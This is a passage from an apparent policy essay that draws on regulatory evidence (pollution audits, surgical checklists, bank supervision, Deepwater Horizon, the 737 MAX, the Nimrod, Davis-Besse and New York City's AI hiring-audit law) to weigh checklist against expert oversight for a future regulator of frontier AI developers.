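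After the experiment, the board acted on the recommendation to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### One surgical checklist, two results

The second Gujarat experiment kept the same form and changed the people who filled it in. Surgeons have tested the reverse, adding a checklist to a job that skilled people already do. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple facts, such as whether the patient has an allergy or anyone has counted the sponges.

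*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist, and in 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison on a far larger scale and found almost no improvement.

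| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101 in Ontario |
| Operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Same-day surgery, before | 10% | 61% |
| Evidence of use | All six tracked safety steps done for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Nearly all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% |

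Part of the explanation must be that Ontario had less to gain. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate afterwards, and most of its patients went home the same day. Within the pilot, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the four sites in poorer countries. At the four in rich countries they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a later study at a Chilean teaching hospital, found almost 30 percent lower odds of dying after the checklist was adopted, and it also attributed Ontario's result to care there already being good.

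Another part of the explanation is probably that Ontario's teams used the checklist less fully than the figures implied. In the pilot, teams completed all six tracked steps for only 57 percent of patients, even with a full-time data collector at every site, so it is hard to believe that ordinary hospitals achieved nearly 100 percent compliance with the whole list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, made this objection in an editorial published alongside the study. A hospital could count an operation as compliant if a nurse ticked the sheet while nobody else in the room was listening.

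The pilot hospitals also had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator in charge and the backing of its management. The research team told the local investigators where their hospital was falling short, visited every site and helped to train staff. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a wider safety programme had matched the pilot's results. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had used some special intervention or educational programme, so a lack of training can't fully explain Ontario's weaker results unless the training was minimal.

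Atul Gawande, the surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, had other objections. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* summarises them: the study may have covered too few operations and too simple a set of cases, and three months may have been too short a wait. The timing objection is fairly weak, because Urbach and colleagues skipped the first three months after adoption and got similar results with longer comparison periods.

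His point about numbers has merit, even though the study covered more than 200,000 operations. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range rules out the pilot's dramatic effect, but if the small drop in the death rate was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be a large benefit from a list that takes a few minutes to read out.

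Neither study had a control group, so other changes made at the same time could have affected the results. In the pilot, staff knew that researchers were watching. Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and reached the conclusion in its title. At one American hospital in the review, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24 to 11.5 percent, while the overall infection rate barely changed. One such result among many comparisons might be luck, but it fits the idea that a checklist helps most where people often make mistakes they know how to avoid.

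An AI overseer can likewise expect its own checklists to do the most for developers that skip well-understood precautions, such as restricting who can copy the model weights, and very little for developers that already take them. If the overseer relies on developers to report their own compliance, it should expect figures like Ontario's whether or not anyone follows the list.

AI forms could copy one feature of the surgical checklist. Before the first cut, the surgeon has to describe any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthesia staff have to raise concerns specific to that patient. Because these questions are open-ended, the answers can include risks that the checklist's writers never thought of. A form could similarly ask Larkfield, the invented company with the browsing agent, "What is most likely to go wrong with this particular system?", which it could not answer by ticking a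 box. Somebody at the overseer would have to know enough to tell a serious answer from an evasive one.

### The supervisors who wouldn't move to Dallas

Removing expert overseers is a more drastic way to learn what they contribute. This happened by accident in the American South in 1983, to the supervisors of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. Twelve regional banks supervised these lenders. The one for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months of getting approval. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit.

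Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that two field agents were left to supervise nearly 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles, and that they divided the territory between them. Nearly all of the staff who stayed were clerical workers or junior assistants. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor was normally responsible for at most three lenders.

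The rules for the federally chartered lenders that Kandrac and Schlusche studied stayed the same, both in this district and elsewhere. Recent laws had allowed these lenders to invest more in commercial property, construction and land development, which were riskier than home loans and which few of their managers understood. At the start of the period, these investments made up about 7.5 percent of assets in the district. After the supervisors left, the share rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere. The lenders' own capital averaged only about 3.5 percent of assets by the mid-1980s, so modest losses on the extra investments could make a lender insolvent.

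Kandrac and Schlusche deal well with the obvious rival explanation, which is that Texas was also in the middle of an oil and property boom. They find the same pattern when they compare Arkansas, which produced little oil, with neighbouring Missouri, and when they compare the district with other oil states. Commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and did not take on extra risk, even though they faced the same local economy and could make the same kinds of loan.

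In early 1986 ten other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many lenders had by then gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The effect of restoring supervision is a little less certain than the effect of losing it, because the government began to change how it organised examination and supervision at about the same time. Failed lenders in the district still cost the insurance fund far more relative to their assets than failures elsewhere, partly because nobody had closed them in time.

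The episode is close to a test of judgement against rote checking. Examiners, who worked for a separate federal office, checked the accounts for technical breaches and had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors could assess the quality of loans and managers, and press a board of directors to change course. The move drove out the supervisors, while the examiners had no such sudden losses. The comparison isn't clean, because the disruption also sharply reduced the number of examinations, so the lenders escaped both kinds of scrutiny.

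Even so, the lenders could take many of these risks legally, so an examiner looking for broken rules would have had little to report. Similarly, an AI developer could satisfy every item on an overseer's list while giving its agents wider powers or cutting testing time. The case also shows how suddenly a small team can lose its expertise. Before the move, the bank's president had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". Rebuilding took more than two years, long enough for several generations of frontier AI models.

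### Closed offices and inconsistent examiners

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices and supervised the nearby banks from further away. Those banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, all of which made them more likely to fail.

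Gopalan and colleagues think that local supervisors had been picking up information that the banks' reported figures captured poorly. That supports keeping people close to AI developers, whose published results leave out a great deal. Banks became riskier after the local offices closed, which is also some evidence that regulatory capture had not cancelled out what the supervisors learned. Local supervisors are the ones most likely to grow friendly with a bank, and if that had outweighed their knowledge, closing their offices should have made little difference or even helped. But these supervisors had an office in the region and the legal power to examine banks, so they were more independent than overseers working at a desk that an AI developer provides and can take back.

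The results of close supervision still depend on who does it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state examiners, who take turns leading the examination of certain American banks. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose a gentler examiner. Both kinds of examiner score the bank on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5, based on factors such as capital, management and earnings. Federal examiners were systematically tougher on the same bank.

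A shared form doesn't guarantee that overseers will be consistent. The state and federal examiners used the same headings and still disagreed, because someone has to judge whether management is good. The rota doesn't show whether the state examiners were too lax or the federal ones too pessimistic.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the same rota to study how examiners' strictness affected banks in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that happened to draw a stricter examiner early on admitted more losses and paid less in dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4 percent, but those that failed did so about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The stricter examiners seem to have caught banks that were already in trouble. The downside was that they also made banks lend less, including in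 categories where few borrowers were defaulting.

The chance assignment of a bank's first examiner had lasting effects. At the height of the crisis, supervisors were short of staff and spent most of their time on banks that already had bad scores, so a bank with a lenient early examiner could escape scrutiny. An AI overseer with six experts would be prone to the same problem. If it decides in its first year that a developer is low-risk, it may not look again for a long time, which is another reason to choose some developers for review at random.

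Examinations also led banks to correct their own reports. Correia and colleagues found that banks were much more likely to revise earlier financial statements just after an examination. Among banks that eventually failed, such corrections account for up to half of the decline in capital over their last five years. Even with every original statement, an overseer would have badly misjudged the banks' health. Unexpected examinations seem to help too. An Italian study that Correia and colleagues cite found that banks were more likely to reclassify loans as bad after them.

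### Why thirty developers are harder to study than 960 plants

None of these researchers directly compared a checklist with deep engagement, and doing so with AI developers would be very hard. Suppose an overseer randomly assigned 15 of its 30 developers to a deep review and the other 15 to a checklist. If half of the checklist group later had a serious failure and only a quarter of the deep-review group did, a standard statistical test would detect even a difference this large only about three times in ten. With 480 developers in each group, as in Gujarat, the test would almost always detect it.

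The developers would also differ too much for the comparison to mean much. Nearly half of the Gujarat plants were in textiles, and Kandrac and Schlusche could match each lender in the Dallas district with a similar one elsewhere, but no other developer is similar enough to OpenAI to serve as its match. If the lottery put the two largest frontier companies in the same group, that alone might determine the result.

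Harm is also harder to measure in AI. The economists in Gujarat could send independent teams to sample water and smoke and compare the results with a legal limit. Doctors can count deaths, and an insurance fund knows what a failed bank cost. An AI overseer has no equally dependable measure of the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and would have to rely on test scores and incident counts.

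So the sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. There is no reason to expect an AI overseer's choices to be three times as good as a lottery, or to expect that paying auditors independently will remove 80 percent of false reports. The directions of the effects are more believable, because they depend on motives that AI companies and their auditors share with the companies and auditors in these studies. An auditor in any industry wants to be hired again, and an AI company with a deadline has the same reason as a Texan lender to do what nobody is checking.

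Frontier developers might react more strongly to extra inspections than factories did. When the economists asked plants in Gujarat about the increase in inspections, the plants underestimated it by more than half, and a plant that hardly notices its inspectors has little reason to clean up. A large AI company with a policy department would notice every visit. It would also quickly learn what inspectors look at and could prepare for it.

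A small overseer could still run some experiments of its own by randomising something more numerous than developers, such as test results. Thirty developers might report several hundred results a year. The overseer could pick a fifth of these at random and have outsiders repeat the tests, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings. It would soon know which developers' figures to trust, but it would learn nothing about dangers that nobody had tested for.

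## What accident investigations found about safety regulators

The experiments on inspectors dealt with harms that people already knew how to measure. Accident investigators begin with a disaster and can often demand documents and testimony that researchers rarely get. Four well-known investigations examined oversight that relied on a fixed list of violations, certification by a company's own employees, a safety case, or inspectors stationed on site.

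### The offshore inspectors' list

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven people died. The overseer was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department.

Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) worked from a standard list of violations, which the agency called "potential incidents of noncompliance" (PINCs) and which operators could read in advance. The *National Office PINC List* (2008) gives each entry a number, a short statement of the requirement, the regulation behind it and the penalty. An inspector who found a violation had to issue a warning, shut down a component or shut down the whole facility, and many entries allowed more than one of these.

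But every entry had to be based on a regulation, and the regulations barely covered the decisions that mattered most at Macondo. Before leaving a well, a crew lowers the pressure inside it to check whether the cement at the bottom holds back the oil and gas. The crew at Macondo misread the result of this negative-pressure test. The US National Commission that investigated the spill found that no rule required the test or specified how to do it, according to a chapter that a blog reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). There were also no detailed requirements for testing the cement.

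BP's choice of steel lining also made the cement job harder. Moving the lining up and down during the job helps to spread cement evenly, but the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the crew couldn't move this one. Nobody acted on evidence before the blowout that valves near the bottom had probably failed to seal. An inspector could have completed the whole list correctly without learning any of this.

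The inspectors would have struggled to go beyond the list. Almost half of those surveyed for the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* (2010) did not think they had received enough training. The agency had no certification exam for them, and some relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that William Reilly, the National Commission's co-chairman, told a hearing that regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology.

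MMS also collected the government's income from offshore drilling, which gave it a reason to want more drilling. The National Commission put only part of the blame on the agency, noting that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger rules and the money to enforce them.

Two months after the explosion, the Interior Secretary abolished MMS and moved its functions to a new bureau. The Interior Department's *Increased Safety Measures Report* (2010) also proposed requiring every operator to adopt a comprehensive safety management system, a move towards the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe. BSEE, the agency that later took over offshore safety, kept the violation list. Its *National Office PINC List* (2015) has the same layout and almost the same preface as the earlier list.

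Keeping the list was reasonable. The negative-pressure test was an established practice that a rule could easily have required, and the Interior Department did require it for deepwater wells later in 2010. This part of the disaster is therefore better evidence against a badly maintained checklist than against checklists in general. However, a box marked "test done" would not have caught the crew's misinterpretation of the test, because they did run it. Catching that error required someone who knew that the pressure readings made no sense if the cement was holding.

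### How the 737 MAX's software escaped full review

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

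The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw Boeing, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked compliance on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 of these Boeing employees per FAA engineer. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

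The FAA delegated more certification tasks to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval. Boeing was meant to handle familiar, low-risk items so that the government's engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it requires someone to identify what is new.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a "new function" could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepted that the FAA had received information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but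 objected to the way Boeing had presented it.

A second investigation supports the view that the information existed but didn't reach the right people in a usable form. The FAA asked experts from nine other aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review the 737 MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that details of the MCAS software had gone to disconnected groups in fragments. The reviewers thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document for working through an unusual problem. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS.

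The FAA originally kept approval of the two most relevant safety analyses for itself. It delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, after asking for corrections. Between the FAA's original decision and the last delegation, Boeing changed the software so that it could act at lower speeds. The review team said this turned a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. The FAA was right to keep the analyses at first, but it delegated them when it had more reason to review them itself.

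A fixed estimate of pilots' response time also contributed to the accidents. FAA guidance for test pilots often assumed one second to recognize a fault and three to react, and manufacturers seem to have designed around the total. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer by a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The review team found no studies to support these times, and part of the guidance dated from 1968. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Several authorized representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA because no specific rule required them to.

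That silence matters more for AI than the staffing ratio does, because a small overseer must rely partly on developers' employees. Boeing's representatives had the expertise, but in a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. Boeing's procedures also put managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers. One engineer who had worked under the previous system said people in his position used to believe they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

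The review team's account of MCAS is mostly about missing information, though the team also questioned whether the FAA's engineers had enough experience. Press coverage put more weight on the agency's skills. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. But better engineers wouldn't have helped much if each had still received only a fragment of the information.

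The review team also found that the rule for approving changes to existing aircraft had worked well for separate changes, and that officials had followed it. But the rule didn't require anyone to examine how the changes worked together. Christopher Hart, the team's chairman, wrote that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety" when systems interact in unforeseeable ways. An AI agent with a new tool, a longer memory and fewer restrictions poses a similar problem, because each change can pass its own test even if the combination is unsafe.

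Before the aircraft flew again, the FAA appointed an independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned software (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS now compares readings from two sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law giving the FAA power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA still delegates work, as aviation authorities around the world do, because it could not do everything itself.

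### The Nimrod's paper safety case

MCAS got too little specific study, whereas the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had a long document devoted entirely to its safety. One of the aircraft, XV230, still caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

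The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, and drew it up with the manufacturer, BAE Systems, in 2004 and 2005. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found the safety case "riddled with errors" and said that it missed the key dangers, in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It had these flaws even though the manufacturer knew the design, the ministry operated the aircraft, and the independent adviser was technically competent.

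He thought the main reason was that everybody already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of collecting old design documents to support that assumption. BAE Systems left roughly 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the ministry's team accepted the work without discovering this. A reviewer who read the document could have asked why most of the hazards had no final assessment, even without understanding fuel systems.

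Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the ministry as having "outsourced its thinking" along with the work. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked enough searching questions. QinetiQ had plenty of experts, so a shortage of them can't fully explain the failure. An adviser's expertise is of little use if nobody expects the adviser to find anything wrong. An AI company's safety case could fail in the same way if its outside reviewer saw the job as helping the company finish on time.

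Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. He listed several, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, including excessive length, obscure language, and consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. In his 2017 speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, he added audits that looked only at process and a lack of input from the people who operated the equipment. These faults make a safety case harder to challenge, so a longer one can easily be worse.

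He also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible because the fuel and the hot pipe that probably ignited it were close together, and both had been there for years. But he knew where the fire had started, while a competent team in 2004 would have had many other hazards to consider and might have ranked this one too low.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government had created that authority in April 2010 as a dedicated regulator for military flying. It rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave had hoped would stop people from starting with the conclusion that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues' presumption that an AI system is unsafe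 has the same purpose.

### On site at Davis-Besse

The Nimrod's reviewers worked mainly from documents, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk around, read internal reports and talk to staff every day. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick contained the reactor's high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but if the lining had ruptured, the reactor would have suffered a serious loss of coolant.

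The corrosion had taken years and left signs. Boric acid from the cooling water had built up on the lid. Rust and acid clogged radiation monitor filters so badly that staff had to change the filters every day or two instead of about once a month. The resident inspectors knew about some of these problems but didn't connect them with damage to the lid.

The NRC set up a task force to find out why, which reported in September 2002. The task force blamed the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, for failing to give safety problems proper attention. But it also found that the NRC had not followed up relevant experience from other plants or put together the information it already had. French engineers had found a cracked nozzle of this kind in 1991. Many people at the NRC believed that boric acid would dry out on a hot lid and do little harm, so they could see the deposits and think they only needed cleaning.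 Inspectors also had little training in this type of corrosion.

The inspectors also depended on information from FirstEnergy, which admitted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million. Access to a site makes deception harder, but the inspectors still had to know which claims to check for themselves.

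A question the NRC sent to dozens of plants led to the discovery of the hole, which inspectors who worked at Davis-Besse had missed. Engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found serious nozzle cracks early in 2001. That August the NRC asked all operators of similar reactors about their nozzles, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. The NRC took a risk when FirstEnergy persuaded it to wait until February.

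The resident inspectors knew the plant better than headquarters did, but they knew less about the rest of the industry. An overseer with a few people embedded at different AI developers could have the same problem, particularly if contracts stop them from telling each other what they find. The NRC responded by improving inspectors' training and encouraging a more questioning attitude. In 2003, it also applied what it had learned from studying this one failure in detail by ordering regular inspections of the reactor lids at every plant of this type.

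### The approvals nobody investigated

Accident investigations can't show how often each kind of oversight fails, because they leave out the cases where it worked. If a resident inspector notices a leak and the plant repairs it, no national commission investigates. A common practice will also turn up in most accidents even if it is harmless. If regulators approve 900 products mainly through company employees and 100 through their own engineers, and 1 percent of each group fails, investigators will find delegation to company employees in nine of the ten failures. They could easily conclude that delegation caused them, even though the products approved by the regulators' engineers failed at the same rate.

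The House committee noted that in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so heavy delegation coexisted with an exceptionally good safety record, at least for a while. That record doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because most of those flights used older designs, and good pilots and maintenance can make up for weak certification.

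After a crash, hindsight also makes an engineer's email asking about a faulty sensor look like a clear warning. At the time, it was one of a great many technical questions, and most of the others presumably had satisfactory answers. The committee collected about 600,000 pages of records, far more than 24 engineers could have read while also certifying aircraft.

Comparing failures with cases that went better can help a little. Boeing had put an earlier version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, and the House committee described how it differed from the version on the 737 MAX.

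| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One |
| Stabilizer movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Harder for pilots to counteract |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out a runaway-stabilizer procedure |

Boeing had therefore already built a safer version for the Air Force's tanker, which is good evidence that somebody could have foreseen the danger. An FAA engineer who knew both aircraft could have asked why the passenger jet had fewer safeguards, and might have exposed the problem just by asking. But the committee did not establish whether the Air Force's oversight produced the safer design or Boeing's engineers chose it for other reasons, so the tanker is weak evidence about which kind of overseer would have foreseen the danger.

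Offshore drilling allows a broader comparison because many of the same companies work under different regulators. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Britain and Norway made operators show how they would control their own risks, and relied less on detailed requirements. The commission took the gap as a sign that regulation and safety culture matter, and that the danger isn't simply inherent in drilling.

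The gap is large, but the regulator's method may not explain all of it, because Britain and Norway also differed from the US in their working practices and labour relations. Deaths at work are also a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The National Commission recognized this when it distinguished occupational safety from process safety. On the day of the explosion, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. Australia also used safety cases offshore, but its Montara well blew out in August 2009, eight months before Macondo.

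An AI overseer could collect better evidence about its own work than accident investigations provide. Each year it could randomly pick a few approvals that had caused no known trouble and investigate them as thoroughly as if they had led to a disaster. If nearly all of them had the same unread pages and late changes, those faults alone would not explain why a particular system failed. If the faults were rare in these approvals but common in the failures, the overseer would have a much better idea of what to fix.

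## What audits and reviews show about checklist oversight of AI

New York State's auditors reviewed 32 companies that a New York City agency had already checked for compliance with the city's law on AI hiring software. The auditors found 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the agency had found only one.

The law covers tools that screen job applicants, which are very different from frontier models. But it has been in force since July 2023 and requires employers to publish their results, so outsiders can check both the companies' paperwork and the agency's review of it. The newer laws on frontier developers have no comparable record yet.

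### What New York City asks of employers

Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

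The bias test is simple arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and racial group, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage.

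Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results.

Employers also decide themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

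When 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, they found audit reports at only 18 and notices to candidates at only 13. The 373 employers without an audit report might be breaking the law, might not use the tools it covers, or might have decided that their tools fall outside its definition. Earlier researchers called this situation "null compliance", according to Gerchick and colleagues. It makes a checklist less useful even for what should be its easiest task, finding missing documents, because an overseer can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

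### One violation or seventeen potential ones

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged that enforcement "ineffective".

Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found the 32 companies' published bias audits, which made the department's work easier at the start. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under this law and so has an interest in how the city polices them.

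Nobody has confirmed the 17 potential violations, partly because the department declined to investigate them all fully. Several could also belong to one company. But even if only half were real, the department would have missed seven or eight.

The reason the department missed them is less clear. It admitted that it had limited technical ability, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). However, it had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for expert help, which it did not consistently use. It also had a formal procedure, an "Enforcement Workbook", but did not use it, according to DLA Piper. A lack of expertise or procedure therefore does not explain much, since both were available to the department.

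The department seems mainly to have lacked the will to look for violations. It told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One test caller was advised to complain to the employer they were reporting.

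Reading 32 published summaries carefully is a small job that would take one person about six and a half weeks, at a full day for each company. The department's claim of limited resources still deserves some sympathy, because it enforces many other laws. The law also gave officials little reason to check the summaries, since an employer that corrected a defective one could then ignore the number in it.

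After the audit, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technologists, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process to find violations that nobody had complained about. The refusal matters more than the promises because rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone that the employer's bias audit was faulty.

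In September 2026 the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The same month the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, so it can take on a technology company. There is much less record of it enforcing Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and the Comptroller's auditors described such actions as rare and found that the department had not followed up to see whether companies fixed the problems.

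### Bias audits that followed the rules and still said little

A better-run department would have found more violations, but it would still have had poor evidence to work with. Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some companies also erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one.

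A few of the audits broke the rules, but Gerchick and colleagues were more troubled by the audits that complied. The law requires auditors to leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation and state how many there were. In 83 percent of the audits, there were some such applicants, and in several they far outnumbered the rest.

Leaving them out can change the result. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

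s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had rejected them all, counting them would lower the women's rate to 40/150, or about 27 percent, and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the impact ratios for every audit that gave enough information. They found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to a single group, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios published to two decimal places.

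Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little hiring history, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In some of these audits, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. With enough random scores, every group's results come out about equal, so such an audit will tend to make any tool look fair, however it treats real applicants.

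The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found different employers reporting many identical results, all in audits by DCI and nearly all for tools from the vendor HireVue. They note that pooling could explain the matches, which may therefore be legal. But a job applicant reading one company's audit usually can't tell how much of the data comes from that company.

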